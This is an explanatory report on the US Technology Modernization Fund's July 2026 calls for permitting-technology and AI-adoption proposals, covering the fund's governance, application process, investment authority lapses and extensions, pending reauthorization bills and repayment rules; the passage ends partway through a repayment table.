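# The Technology Modernization Fund's July 2026 Calls for Permitting Technology and AI Proposals

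## The Technology Modernization Fund and how it pays for projects

The Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) is a US government fund that pays for federal agencies' technology projects and expects the agencies to pay the money back. In July 2026 the fund invited proposals in two areas: permitting technology (the software and data agencies use to handle environmental reviews and permit applications) and the adoption of artificial intelligence (AI). The TMF's *2026 Call for Proposals* (2026) gave agencies until July 24 to apply, and agencies could still propose ideas outside the two areas. Will (2026) reported in *New TMF investments* that on September 30 the fund listed four new investments, worth about $83 million in total, at the Departments of State, Agriculture and Transportation.

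### Why Congress created the fund

Federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on information technology (IT), and about 80 percent of it goes to operating and maintaining existing systems. Those figures come from *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), the fourth audit of the fund by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which publishes one every two years. Many of the existing systems are legacy systems, which are outdated but still needed by an agency. Some run on hardware or software that the vendor no longer supports, with security holes that are very hard or very expensive to close. GAO has listed the government's management of IT as a high-risk area since 2015.

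Replacing a legacy system costs the most at the start, and any savings come years later. Such projects are hard to fund from agency budgets because Congress appropriates much of agencies' operating money one year at a time, and agencies draft their requests long before they know how much they will get. An agency also has to keep paying for the old system until the new one works. Keeping the old system is therefore often the cheapest choice in any single year, even when a replacement would cost less over a decade.

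Presenting the July calls, Jessie Posilkin, the fund's acting director, wrote that the fund exists for moments when agencies cannot wait for budget and procurement cycles, according to FedScoop's *TMF wants to fund AI, faster permitting tech projects*. In its AI call, *Advancing American AI in Agencies*, the Technology Modernization Fund (2026) singled out small agencies, which need modernization as much as large ones do but have less buying power and less freedom to move capital. The permitting call, *Speeding and Scaling 21st-Century Permitting*, sought proposals that the Technology Modernization Fund (2026) said often struggle to win funding or agency leaders' support.

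### The 2017 Act and who does what

In December 2017 the U.S. Congress passed the Modernizing Government Technology Act as part of that year's defense authorization law. The Act addressed the budget problem in two ways. It allowed the largest departments and agencies to set up IT working capital funds, in which they could keep money for three years. It also created the TMF, a single fund in the Treasury open to agencies across the government, and authorized $250 million for it in each of fiscal years 2018 and 2019. The TMF is a revolving fund, so repayments go back into it and can be invested again. The money does not expire, but the legal authority to make new investments can.

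The General Services Administration (GSA) administers the fund. The fund can transfer money to an agency to improve, retire or replace existing systems, or to buy and run products and services that make the whole government more efficient and secure. It cannot pay for anything that Congress has denied or restricted. A small program office inside GSA has done the daily work since March 2018. According to the fund, the office's staff advise agencies on their drafts, write the agreements, track the projects and prepare the Board's meetings. GSA officials told GAO that the office cost about $21.2 million to run from October 2018 through December 2024.

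The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues the rules GSA follows in running the fund, and it must approve any change to the repayment terms. Its budget examiners also check each project's finances before the final vote and again before money is transferred.

The TMF Board evaluates the proposals. The Act requires its criteria to include the security, privacy and operational risks that a project addresses, the project's impact across government, and its probability of success. The Board recommends which projects to fund, and the Act requires the GSA Administrator to spend the money in accordance with those recommendations. The Board also monitors funded projects and can recommend that GSA suspend or end their funding.

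The agency that receives the money runs the project, and applicants have to show that agency employees, not contractors, will lead the work.

### The Board and its vacancies

The Act provides for seven voting members. The chair is the head of OMB's Office of Electronic Government, better known as the Federal Chief Information Officer (Federal CIO). A senior technology official from GSA holds the other permanent seat. The Secretary of Homeland Security appoints one member from the department's cybersecurity arm, and the Director of OMB appoints the remaining four. These five serve one-year terms, renewable up to four times. No member receives extra pay.

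Every seat on the TMF Board was filled in October 2024, according to GSA's *TMF Board spearheads federal technology evolution* (2024). Two years later the Board had fewer members. Greg Barbaccia, the Federal CIO, left government on August 31, 2026, so the Board had no chair one month before the fund was due to announce its new investments. OMB had confirmed his departure date in Federal News Network's *Federal CIO Barbaccia leaving in August* (2026).

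In early September the fund added four people to its Board. Carter Farmer, CIO of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), became a full voting member. Nikki Collier of the Department of Justice, Thomas Flagg of OMB and Jeffrey Post of GSA joined as alternates, who vote only when the Board needs them to reach a quorum. Will (2026), in *TMF adds new board members from DOJ, EPA, GSA, OMB*, noted that it was unclear whether Flagg, the deputy Federal CIO, would fill the empty permanent seat in the meantime. The table compares the Board of October 2024 with the voting members listed on the Technology Modernization Fund's *Permanent members* page in mid-November 2026.

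| Seat under the Act | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair (Federal CIO) | Clare Martorana | None listed |
| GSA technology official | David Shive | David Shive |
| Homeland Security member | Chris Butera | None listed |
| Four members appointed by OMB | Sheena Burrell (National Archives), Pritha Mehra (Postal Service), Katherine Sickbert (Federal Reserve Board), Harrison Smith (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) | Bridget Carper Arnone (Energy), Carter Farmer (EPA), Ethan Klein (White House science office), Pritha Mehra (Postal Service) |

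The chair may soon be filled. Will and Alder (2026), in *EPA CIO Carter Farmer picked to be the new federal CIO*, reported on September 30 that several sources had named Farmer as the White House's choice. The post would give him a permanent seat on the Board but vacate the one he holds now, so the Board would still have only five of its seven voting members until OMB and Homeland Security made further appointments. The missing Homeland Security member is arguably the more awkward gap, since Congress set up the fund partly to improve cybersecurity.

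### From first idea to first payment

An agency can bring an idea to the fund at any time. It discusses the idea with program office staff, then writes an Initial Project Proposal, a short first application on a standard template. The program office and OMB review the draft before it goes to the Board. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Our process* gives an estimate of 6 to 16 weeks from the idea to the Board's first vote.

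The July 2026 calls added a round of expert vetting before the Board's review. Agencies sent their proposals to OMB and GSA. Experts in modernization and federal AI were to examine the AI proposals, while experts in modernization and permitting were to examine the permitting proposals. The fund also planned to coordinate its review of permitting proposals with the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that coordinates environmental review policy, and the Permitting Council, which coordinates permits for large projects. Both have their own funding and priorities in this field.

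The Board's first vote decides only whether the agency may prepare a Full Project Proposal, which breaks the project into milestones and sets out a detailed financial plan. The agency's team attends workshops while writing it and rehearses its pitch with the program office. Most of the financial review also happens at this stage, under the rules in the Technology Modernization Fund's *Funding & repayment* (2025). The agency's chief financial officer must agree with the estimates of costs and savings. OMB's examiners then ask which Treasury account the repayments will come from and which other spending the agency will cut to make room for them. The team can present to the Board for the final vote only after this review.

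Going from full proposal to funding decision normally takes another 18 to 20 weeks. An agency can expect its first money 7 to 8 months after submitting the initial proposal, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Agency & project fit*. The schedule for the July calls was much shorter, with 68 days between the July 24 deadline and the planned announcement on September 30. That is about half the usual time for the full-proposal stage alone, although the fund urged agencies to apply early.

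After a favorable vote, GSA and the agency sign a written agreement, notify Congress and announce the investment. The agreement states the amount and purpose of the money, the schedule for transfers and repayments, the expected savings, the plan for buying products and services, and how GSA and the Board will oversee the work. It also legally requires the agency to repay the agreed share.

GSA transfers the money in stages. For projects that improve or replace existing systems, the Act requires this and ties each transfer to measurable milestones, unless the Administrator documents a compelling reason to do otherwise. The first transfer follows the signatures. The Board then votes at each meeting on whether to release the next portion, and OMB must agree before GSA transfers it. The announced figure is therefore a maximum. When the fund lists $83 million of new investments, agencies may draw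 up to that amount if their projects go to plan, and they owe repayment only on what they have drawn.

Teams report regularly on spending and results for as long as the project lasts, and the Board can ask GSA to withhold the next transfer from a project in trouble. OMB must keep a public list of projects, including delays and cost overruns, and update it at least every quarter.

### How the money differs from an appropriation, a grant or a loan

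Congress ordinarily appropriates money to an agency for a stated purpose, usually with an expiry date, and the agency does not repay it. Congress gave the TMF its money in bulk and left the choice of projects to the Board. The money GSA transfers to an agency stays available until spent, and the agency repays the fund from later appropriations, normally within five years. OMB does not let agencies request a larger total budget to cover repayments, so they have to find the money within their existing base, for instance by ending contracts or switching off old systems. For an agency that repays in full, the fund moves spending earlier without increasing the total.

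The Act makes repayment workable by letting an agency record each payment in the year it falls due. Federal agencies ordinarily have to record a commitment when they make it, which would put the full cost in the first year's budget, where the agency could not afford it. Under the Act's rule, an agency that draws $20 million and repays all of it in equal parts over five years can plan for $4 million a year.

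TMF funding is less like a grant. A federal grant usually goes to a recipient outside the federal government, such as a state or a university, and the recipient keeps it. Only federal agencies can receive TMF money, and the courts, the legislative branch and the Smithsonian Institution do not qualify. TMF funding somewhat resembles a grant when GSA and OMB accept partial repayment, because the agency keeps the rest.

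FedScoop and others call the fund's payments to agencies loans, which is fairly accurate. An agency has to repay the money even if its project saves nothing. Unlike a commercial lender, however, the fund does not charge interest to make a profit. GSA used to charge agencies a fee on top of the amount they received, but its officials told GAO that it had dropped the fee after Congress enlarged the fund in 2021. The lender and borrower are also parts of the same government, and if an agency is more than 90 days late at the end of its repayment period, GSA can collect the money through a transfer between Treasury accounts.

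### The size of the portfolio

GAO found that by June 2025 the fund had invested about $1.03 billion in 68 unclassified projects at 40 agencies and offices. Most of its capital came from the American Rescue Plan Act of March 2021, which added $1 billion, twice what the 2017 Act had authorized for the fund's first two years combined.

The average investment is about $15 million, but amounts vary widely. The Department of Agriculture alone received $220,000 for a project on cloud adoption and $64 million to modernize its networks. The fund now advises applicants that competitive projects cost less than $25 million and take no more than three years. Agencies spend much of the money on contractors, whom they mostly choose through competition. GAO examined 177 contract actions from March 2023 to June 2025 and found that agencies had awarded 154 competitively and documented an authorized exception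 for each of the other 23.

The fund's investments over its first seven years total roughly 1 percent of what federal agencies spend on technology in a single year. The fund is too small to replace the government's legacy systems by itself, so its effect depends largely on which projects the Board picks and whether other agencies can reuse the results. Most of the 68 projects were still under way in June 2025. Agencies had completed 11, canceled seven, and saved about $13.5 million, a small fraction of the savings they expected.

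## What the July 2026 calls asked for, and what "shovel-ready" meant

The July 2026 calls offered agencies a quick way into this portfolio if their projects were "high-impact and shovel-ready." The fund defined neither term, so readers have to infer their meaning from the application form, the fund's general advice to applicants, and what its acting director said while the calls were open.

### The terms of the calls

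The permitting call and the AI call are separate documents with largely the same terms. Any federal agency could apply with a project of any size. Proposals that met the July 24 deadline could be selected and announced by September 30, but the Technology Modernization Fund did not guarantee selection or an announcement.

The Technology Modernization Fund's permitting call was for agencies carrying out the Permitting Technology Action Plan, CEQ's plan for modernizing the government's permitting software. The AI call was for agencies whose gaps in skills and infrastructure kept them from adopting AI responsibly, and it covered projects to prepare for AI, pilot it or put it into regular use.

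The Technology Modernization Fund's *TMF Initial Project Proposal (IPP)* (2026), a template dated June 8, allows six pages, and the fund does not consider anything longer. The word limits on its main written answers add up to 1,150. An agency still needs to know a good deal before it can write them. It has to explain how it estimated the cost, measure how things work now, give dates for its milestones, and say which spending it will cut to repay the fund. It also has to name a project sponsor and sponsors from the chief information officer's and chief financial officer's sides.

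### Two weeks to apply and 68 days to decide

The calls were on the fund's website by July 7. Press reports, such as Global Government Forum's *US Technology Modernization Fund seeks proposals on accelerating permitting technology* (2026), date them to July 9, when acting director Posilkin posted about them on LinkedIn. An agency that saw the calls on July 7 had 17 days to apply, while one that learned of them from Posilkin's post had 15.

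That left 68 days, until September 30, for every step from expert vetting to the Board's final vote. The calls allowed about 12 weeks from publication to announcement, while the Technology Modernization Fund usually estimates 24 to 36 weeks for the whole process.

The Board was already making its decisions by August 27, 34 days after the deadline, according to *TMF wants to 'experiment' with its own AI model* (Will, 2026). Either agencies and reviewers worked very fast that summer, or some projects were well advanced before the calls came out.

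### What "high-impact" meant

At a July 14 event hosted by the trade outlet MeriTalk, Posilkin gave the clearest account of what counted as impact. She said proposals that describe a technology without any outcome are not worth the time. She wanted faster services, more productive staff and a better experience for the public. In her view, moving a paper process online was not enough unless it made something faster, and there was no gain in replacing a legacy system with an equally mediocre one.

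Posilkin described a Department of Labor project to streamline labor certification forms as an example of good accounting. The department counted what it would save on paper, storage, postage, trucking and staff time, along with the benefits of the digital forms. She thought the savings on trucking alone might have come to another million dollars.

In its written advice, the Technology Modernization Fund also tells applicants to quantify the benefits they expect, such as lower costs or less paperwork, and to say whether other agencies would benefit. In the AI call, it favored projects whose results other agencies could reuse. In the permitting call, it was particularly interested in "lower-profile, yet high-impact" gaps. "High-impact", then, meant that the agency could forecast a measurable improvement in its services or its staff's work, preferably one that other agencies could share.

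One weakness of this standard is that agencies make the forecasts themselves. Another is that the number of hours a system saves depends heavily on how many people use it, so a large department can usually promise more hours than a small agency with equal need. Neither call explains how the Board would compare the two.

### What "shovel-ready" meant

In construction, a project is shovel-ready when its planning and engineering are far enough along for work to begin soon after the money arrives. Software projects need no site preparation, and the Technology Modernization Fund's advice on competitive proposals suggests that a shortage of people or a missing contract is more likely to delay them. The fund looks for executive sponsors from finance, technology and the program itself, a project lead with real authority, and staff with the necessary skills. It asks for realistic schedules for buying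 and hiring, and encourages agencies to use existing contracts. It also looks for evidence supporting the chosen approach, such as user research or a cost analysis.

A reasonable definition of "shovel-ready" is that the agency could start the project soon after the first transfer because it already had a leader, a team, a route to a contract and a way to repay.

Little of this was new. In 2024, Larry Bafundo, then the fund's executive director, described similar criteria in Federal News Network's *TMF Board fine tunes criteria as funding becomes tighter*. He wanted projects that were very likely to succeed and have an impact, and that could deliver value in short increments. "Shovel-ready" was probably shorthand for these older criteria, with more weight on an early start.

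The table lists three qualities that are easy to confuse with readiness and shows how a project could have each one without being shovel-ready.

| Quality | Meaning | Why the project may still not be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Delay would do serious harm | The old system is failing, but nobody has planned its replacement |
| Already funded | The agency has money for the work | The agency has no team or contract to carry it out |
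| Technically mature | The technology works reliably elsewhere | The agency's data are too disorganized to use with it |

On the application form, agencies describe the urgency of the problem over the next one to three years and their support for the project in separate answers. Projects with other funding were still eligible, since the fund was willing to speed up permitting work already under way, but it expected applicants to list the other sources and show which activities each would pay for. The AI call invited agencies to experiment with emerging tools, so an agency could be ready to start a pilot even if the technology itself was unproven.

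The Technology Modernization Fund's 2024 AI call set no deadline and offered three routes, depending on how far along an agency was. Agencies that had done significant prototyping and user research could ask for more than $6 million through the normal process. Agencies with some research behind them could seek up to $6 million for a pilot lasting no more than 18 months, and their first proposal also served as the full one. Agencies still exploring could ask for help in reaching the pilot stage. The July 2026 calls instead had a single deadline and a single form, though the program office offered consultations.

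### The phrase in the 2009 stimulus

"Shovel-ready" became a familiar phrase in American politics with the 2009 economic stimulus. The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act provided $787 billion in spending and tax measures during a severe recession, and Congress wanted projects to begin while the economy still needed help. Section 1602 set a goal of using at least half the funds for activities that could start within 120 days, according to *Questions & Answers on American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009 (ARRA)* (2009).

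GAO's *Recovery Act* (2010) cites officials from the National Association of Counties, who said that local officials had each interpreted the undefined term "shovel-ready" in their own way. Some localities applied it to projects whose background work was unfinished. Verifying readiness also took time. The Federal Emergency Management Agency ran rigorous technical reviews of its fire station grants, partly to check that the projects were ready, and this affected when they could start.

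Officials committed money quickly where they had already prepared. The Department of Agriculture put its farm operating loan money into a backlog of approved applications and committed nearly all of it within three weeks. NASA officials estimated that about 80 percent of their programs consisted of changes to existing contracts. Many state transportation departments chose repaving, which needed little environmental clearance. Massachusetts generally passed over projects that needed permits from the Army Corps of Engineers or the Coast Guard, because those permits typically took a year or more. Smaller localities, many of them rural, told GAO that they lacked the staff to understand and apply for the grants.

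By May 2011 the Department of Transportation had committed about 95 percent of its stimulus money to more than 15,000 projects. Most of the highway money went to pavement, and GAO's *Recovery Act* (2011) found the long-term benefits of the transportation spending unclear. President Obama, who had popularized the term "shovel-ready," had already admitted that "there's no such thing as shovel-ready projects" (Halbur, *Obama Concedes Problems With "Shovel-Ready" Requirement*, 2010).

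The stimulus was partly meant to spend money quickly, so it is an imperfect guide to the TMF. But the TMF could easily have the same selection problem. When a funder rewards an early start, money tends to go to projects that are already planned, which may not be the most important ones.

### The case for a fast call

The case for the calls is that agencies cannot wait for the usual budget and procurement cycles, that useful but obscure projects struggle to get funded, and that the fund can move fast enough to help.

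The claim about waiting is stronger for budgets than for procurement. AI products can change a great deal between an agency's budget request and the arrival of the money. Posilkin argued that flexible upfront funding lets agencies move faster, Global Government Forum reported, and TMF money does spare an agency the wait for its next appropriation. The relief is temporary because the agency typically starts repaying within a year of the first transfer. The agency must also still follow federal procurement rules. The fund can advise on procurement and favor applicants with existing contracts, but its money does not shorten the process.

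The evidence on obscure projects is mixed. Permitting software already had other funding before the calls. The Permitting Council (2024) listed investments that included environmental screening for applications to a federal broadband program and an application portal at the Department of Agriculture. The fund knew about such funding, since it asked applicants to list any money they had from CEQ and the Permitting Council. The claim could still hold, because less visible work, such as making old databases compatible, can go unfunded even when the field as a whole has money.

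A bigger difficulty is that the permitting call sought the kind of projects that often lack money or leadership support, but the fund's form requires three named sponsors, and a bureau inside a department also needs a sponsor at department level. Agency leaders might back an obscure project for a chance at outside money, but they had about two weeks to do so.

Repayment creates a similar conflict. The Technology Modernization Fund (2025) had acknowledged that requiring full repayment discouraged a diverse set of proposals. The permitting call still favored applicants who prioritized full repayment, and the form marks a 100 percent rate as the most competitive. A project that improves data for many agencies may save its own agency little money, so its sponsors would struggle to promise full repayment.

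The fund's record gives some support to the claim that it can move fast. In 2018, a first proposal was only two pages long and the Board took about a week to vote on it, according to Federal Times' *How agencies can get money from the government shark tank* (2018), though this was only the first of two votes. By 2026, the fund had a team of eight that also looked after existing projects, and its Board had several vacancies. It still listed four investments on September 30, as planned.

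The State Department's project, one of the four, is poor evidence of speed. It had started in July, and Will reported that the fund had transferred more than half of the project's money by the time of the announcement, so it was almost certainly in preparation before the calls. The fund therefore showed that it could announce investments on schedule, which is weaker than showing that it could take a new idea from proposal to approval in 68 days.

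### Who could use a two-week window

The main objection to the calls is that a short window favors agencies with proposals already written over agencies with the greatest need. An agency can fill in six pages quickly, but finding a budget cut to cover repayment and getting a chief financial officer to sponsor the proposal can take much longer. Agencies that had already done this work for an earlier application or a rejected budget request had a large head start. The fund added to that advantage by encouraging early submissions to help speed up its review.

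The objection is stronger for the AI call. The Technology Modernization Fund intended that call for agencies with gaps in skills and infrastructure, and described some small agencies as having an "outsized need" for modernization. Those agencies are among the least likely to have a proposal on file or staff free to write one. Small localities had the same problem with the stimulus grants. The Fund reduced the problem by inviting projects that only prepare an agency for AI. An agency with disorganized data could propose to organize it, and might be ready to start that project long before it was ready to use AI. The agency would still need a sponsor, a budget and a repayment plan by July 24.

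All four investments went to large departments, which is consistent with the objection but does not prove it. Small agencies may not have applied, or the Board may have judged their projects weaker for reasons unrelated to the deadline.

Posilkin had already replied in her July 9 post, which FedScoop and MeriTalk both quoted. She wrote that the call was moving fast "partly out of necessity," because the fund's authority to make new investments would end on September 30 unless Congress acted. She added that the fund could do more with more time but would meet as much of the need as it could. On this view, a longer and fairer call was not possible. If the fund had given agencies until September to apply, it would have had almost no time to decide, and about $200 million might have sat unused because the fund could no longer invest it.

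That is a good answer to the criticism that the fund should have waited. It does not show that the money went where the need was greatest, and Posilkin did not claim that it would. It also doesn't explain why the calls came out only in July, although the form was ready on June 8 and Posilkin was already discussing the $200 million publicly that month. Even two or three more weeks would have roughly doubled the time agencies had to apply.

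Congress eventually moved the cutoff to December 11 through the stopgap bill described in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026), which gave the fund another 72 days. Agencies that had missed the July deadline could use that time only if the fund again moved much faster than usual, because a proposal begun in October would normally not reach a decision until the following spring or summer.

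## The money available and the authority to invest it

In July 2026, Posilkin called the fund's $200 million "quite the drop in the bucket" compared with the government's technology problems, according to FedScoop's *Senate stopgap would extend TMF's new project deadline*. How much the fund could do with that money depended on how long Congress let it keep investing and how much agencies paid back.

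### Appropriations, balance, repayments and authority

An appropriation is money that Congress gives the fund. An authorization of appropriations only says how much Congress may give later. The 2017 Act authorized $500 million over two years, but Congress provided much less. It had appropriated about $1.23 billion by February 2023, by GAO's count, and $1 billion of that came from the American Rescue Plan Act. Ordinary spending bills had supplied only about $230 million in five years. For the period through fiscal year 2025, GAO gives a net total of "over $1 billion," which allows for money that Congress took back. (The federal fiscal year runs from October to September and takes the name of the year in which it ends.)

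Congress is unlikely to refill the fund soon. In August 2026, the pending appropriations bill for fiscal year 2027 included $5 million for the TMF, and neither chamber had voted on it. The average TMF investment is three times that amount, and the program office alone has cost about $3.4 million a year to run.

The money the fund holds at a given moment includes amounts awarded to approved projects that have not yet drawn them, so the unawarded balance is more useful to an applicant. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, used information from GSA to put the unawarded balance at around $240 million in 2026. This figure changes as the Board makes awards and agencies repay the fund.

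Repayments are a separate source of money. GSA told CBO that agencies could still return $190 million after 2026 on projects the fund had already approved, a small amount compared with the $1.03 billion the fund had invested by June 2025. Some agencies had already repaid, but the fund had also let many keep part of the money.

The authority to invest is legal permission to start new projects. It adds no money to the fund, which can have plenty of money and still lack that permission.

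| Term | Meaning | Latest figure or date |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriations | Money Congress has given the fund | Over $1 billion, net, through fiscal year 2025 |
| Unawarded balance | Money in the fund that no project has been promised | $240 million in CBO's 2026 estimate; $200 million according to Posilkin in July |
| Repayments due | Money agencies owe on earlier projects | $190 million, of which CBO expects $100 million to arrive |
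| Authority to invest | Permission to start new projects | Ends December 11, 2026 |

### The lapse of December 2025

Under the 2017 Act, the fund's authority to make new investments would end two years after GAO issued its third audit report. GAO's *Office of Management and Budget/General Services Administration* (2022), a legal decision mostly about repayment, explains this rule in a footnote. The two years ended on December 12, 2025.

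The lapse froze nearly $200 million, according to FedScoop's *Congress tees up spending package to extend TMF authorization through September*. The money stayed in the fund, and agencies still owed their repayments, so any that arrived that winter would have added to the frozen balance. Under the law as CBO describes it, GSA can keep using the balance after the authorization expires to cover running costs and pay for projects already in progress, but it cannot make new awards.

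Few people in Congress seem to have wanted the fund's authority to lapse. The House passed a bill in May 2024 to extend the fund through 2031, and a Senate committee approved it 10 to 1, as Nextgov's *Senate panel advances House-led TMF update* (2024) reported. The bill went no further. Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, introduced reauthorization bills in three successive Congresses, but none got through the Senate, where some members of the Appropriations Committee had resisted them. Industry groups told FedScoop that the lapse was partly procedural, because a 43-day government shutdown had pushed many other matters to the end of 2025.

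Congress revived the authority in early 2026 through a package of full-year spending bills that extended it to September 30. When appropriators published the text in January, the fund had been unable to make new awards for more than a month.

### Extensions by stopgap

The next extension came in a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps the government funded until full-year spending bills pass. The House passed a "clean" version that did not extend the TMF, so new projects would still have had to stop on September 30. The Senate wrote its own version, in which Section 2014 extends the fund and its Board for as long as the continuing resolution lasts, according to *Division A*, a summary of the bill by Senate Appropriations Committee staff.

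The Senate passed its version 90 to 6 on August 8, and the House accepted it 370 to 48 on September 1. Smith (2026) reported in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* that the president signed it the next day. The law gave the fund more time but no additional money.

Congress could keep the government open in December and still let the TMF's authority lapse if the bill it passes doesn't specifically extend that authority.

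As of December 6, 2026, Congress had not passed that bill, and for weeks senators had expected another continuing resolution. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, said in November that nobody was talking about finishing the full-year bills and that the new resolution would probably run until February or March. The administration had reportedly suggested March 31, while some Democrats preferred February (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

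On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward a larger package. It would combine a stopgap with the annual defense policy bill, the farm bill and other year-end business, according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. Both parties sounded hopeful that day, although they were still negotiating limits on the war with Iran. Thune said the text would have to appear before Monday, December 7, to meet the deadline, according to *US lawmakers hopeful about avoiding gov't shutdown before Dec 11 deadline*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post.

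Without a text, no one could tell whether the package would cover the TMF. Congress created the fund in a defense bill, so there is precedent for including it in one. If Congress does nothing by December 11, the fund will be back where it was a year earlier. The projects it announced in September could continue because they would already be in progress.

### The bill to extend the fund to 2032

A longer extension has been pending in Congress since 2025 in two bills, both called the Modernizing Government Technology Reform Act. Mace and Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, sponsored the House bill, H.R. 2985, which Mace had worked on with Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat who died in May 2025. Senators Jerry Moran and Gary Peters introduced the Senate bill, S. 3306, ten days before the lapse.

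The House Oversight Committee approved H.R. 2985 by 42 votes to 0 on February 4, 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bills to fund TMF, overhaul IT procurement move forward in House*. In May, Legilist's bill-tracking page, *Modernizing Government Technology Reform Act*, still listed that as the latest action. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pass S.3306/H.R.2985* urged Congress to act before the September expiry, but Congress chose the short extension instead. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

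The U.S. Senate's *Modernizing Government Technology Reform Act* (2025) would let the fund make new investments until the end of 2032. Agencies would have to repay enough to keep the fund "operational" until it closes, a condition that applies to the fund's total balance. The bill would require full repayment only for the services GSA provides in direct support of a project. The House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) describes similar terms in the House version, including a new requirement that agencies reimburse administrative fees.

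The amount agencies would have to repay depends on the meaning of "operational," which the Senate bill does not define. If it means only that GSA can pay the program office, about $20 million would last through 2032 at the office's past rate of spending, and GSA could let agencies keep most of what they receive. If it means that the fund can keep making investments of a useful size, agencies would have to return far more. The bill would also make an agency's ability to repay one of the Board's formal criteria, which suggests that its sponsors intended the stricter meaning.

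The Senate bill would also change the selection criteria for calls like those of July 2026. The Board must currently give weight to projects with the greatest impact across government. Under the bill, it would instead give weight to those with the greatest impact on modernizing, retiring or replacing legacy systems. The fund could still pay for a new tool that helps an agency do its work, but an AI project that left the old systems in place would probably be less competitive.

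The bill would also oblige agencies to tell OMB which old systems worry them most:

1. OMB issues guidance within 180 days of the bill becoming law.
2. Each agency's chief information officer has another 180 days to list its high-risk legacy systems. These are outdated systems so important that losing one would endanger security, privacy or the agency's work.
3. Within 90 days of receiving the lists, the Federal CIO picks the 10 systems that pose the greatest risks to the government.
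4. OMB sends all the lists to Congress and GAO within 14 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

Congress would receive its first list no later than about 15 months after the bill became law, and agencies would update their lists every year. The House committee called the lists a new oversight tool because Congress could compare the systems most at risk with the projects the Board had funded. An amendment by James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, would require GAO to report on that comparison. The Board currently chooses among the proposals agencies submit, and an agency can decide not to submit one for its worst system.

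### Why an extension without new money has a cost

CBO estimated that H.R. 2985 would increase federal spending by $300 million from 2026 to 2036, even though the bill would give the fund no new money. CBO compared the bill with the law at the time, under which the authority to invest the fund's money would end in September 2026 and most of that money would go unspent. GSA would spend it if the authority were extended.

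CBO expected GSA to award $40 million of the $240 million balance by the end of September, leaving $200 million. It added $100 million in later repayments and spread the resulting $300 million over 2027 to 2033, at $50 million a year for the first five years.

Under this method, an extension appears to cost more when agencies repay more reliably, because the fund can spend the repayments again. CBO noted that the cost would rise if agencies repaid more than $100 million. The $300 million figure is a sensible forecast of federal spending, but a poor measure of whether the fund is a good use of money Congress has already provided.

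### How much agencies have to repay

When the fund began in 2018, it required full repayment plus a fee to cover its running costs. The fee raised little at first. By the time of GAO's 2019 review, GSA had committed about $1.2 million to running costs and recovered about 3 percent of it.

The repayment rules loosened in 2021, after the American Rescue Plan Act multiplied the fund's money. Agencies could apply for "partial" repayment, which GAO describes as at least 25 percent but less than the full amount, or for "minimal" repayment of less than 25 percent.

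Senators Rob Portman and Cindy Hyde-Smith asked GAO whether the fund could legally accept less than full repayment. In July 2022, GAO answered that it could, within limits. Under the 2017 Act, agencies "shall reimburse" the fund, so GSA and OMB cannot excuse an agency from paying altogether. But the Act also requires GSA and OMB to set the amounts at a level that keeps the fund solvent. GAO reasoned that this requirement would be pointless if every agency had to repay everything. A fund that always recovered all its money and its running costs could not become insolvent, since the Antideficiency Act already bars it from spending more than it has. Lawyers try to read a statute so that every clause has an effect, so GAO concluded that Congress must have left room for less than full repayment.

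GAO set no minimum percentage for repayment, but it said that GSA and OMB must manage the fund as if Congress will never add to it. This is a loose limit, because a fund can shrink a great deal and remain solvent. GAO ruled only on what the law allows, not on whether partial repayment was wise.

GSA has tightened the terms twice since then.

| From | Terms for new projects |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Full repayment plus a fee |
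| 2021 | Full, partial or minimal repayment |
| February 2024 | At least 50 percent, unless GSA and OMB approve an exception |
| May 2025 | Full repayment preferred, with partial repayment still possible |

The May 2025 change was partly in wording. The Technology Modernization Fund's February 2024 guidance asked an agency seeking partial repayment whether it could repay 50 or 75 percent. The fund's current guidance requires the agency to explain why it cannot repay everything. Nextgov's *GSA pushes full repayment for the Technology Modernization Fund* (2025) says partial repayment "isn't fully out of the question," since GSA asked only for plans that prioritized full repayment "whenever possible."

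### When agencies have to pay

An agency must make its first payment within 12 months of a transfer or six months after finishing the project, whichever comes first. It should finish paying within five years of the first transfer. The payments should be roughly equal, and the agency may not leave most of the debt to the later years. OMB can approve a longer period, but only before the Board's final vote.

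Suppose GSA transfers money to an agency on March 1, 2027, for a 15-month project. The first payment is due by March 1, 2028, before the project ends, and the last by March 1, 2032. If the work took only two months, the first payment would be due by November 1, 2027. Most agencies therefore start repaying before a new system has had time to save them money, so OMB requires them to find the payments elsewhere in their budgets.

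Agencies can repay the fund by cutting other spending, but the guidance also suggests splitting the cost among the bureaus that benefit. An agency that runs a platform for others can charge them a fee and use the proceeds to repay the fund, as long as it has separate legal authority to collect the fee. It still owes the money if its customers don't pay.

Transfers may be slower than these rules imply. Under the guidance, GSA is expected to commit money to a project for no more than two years from the first transfer, but CBO says transfers take three to five years.

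### What $200 million can support

A simplified example illustrates the effect of the repayment rate. In it, a fund invests $200 million at once, agencies repay in five equal annual installments, and the fund invests again only after each round of repayments is complete. The example ignores running costs and inflation.

At a 50 percent rate, agencies return $20 million a year, or $100 million after five years. The fund invests that and gets $50 million back, then $25 million, and so on. The rounds add up as follows:

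$200 million + $100 million + $50 million + $25 million + … = $400 million

The original $200 million thus supports about $400 million of projects before the fund is empty. In general, the total is the starting sum divided by the share that agencies do not repay. If agencies repay in full, they return $40 million a year, so after five years the fund has $200 million again and can invest it again for as long as its authority lasts.

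| Repayment rate | Returned each year, first round | Projects supported after two rounds | Projects supported in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $10 million | $250 million | About $267 million |
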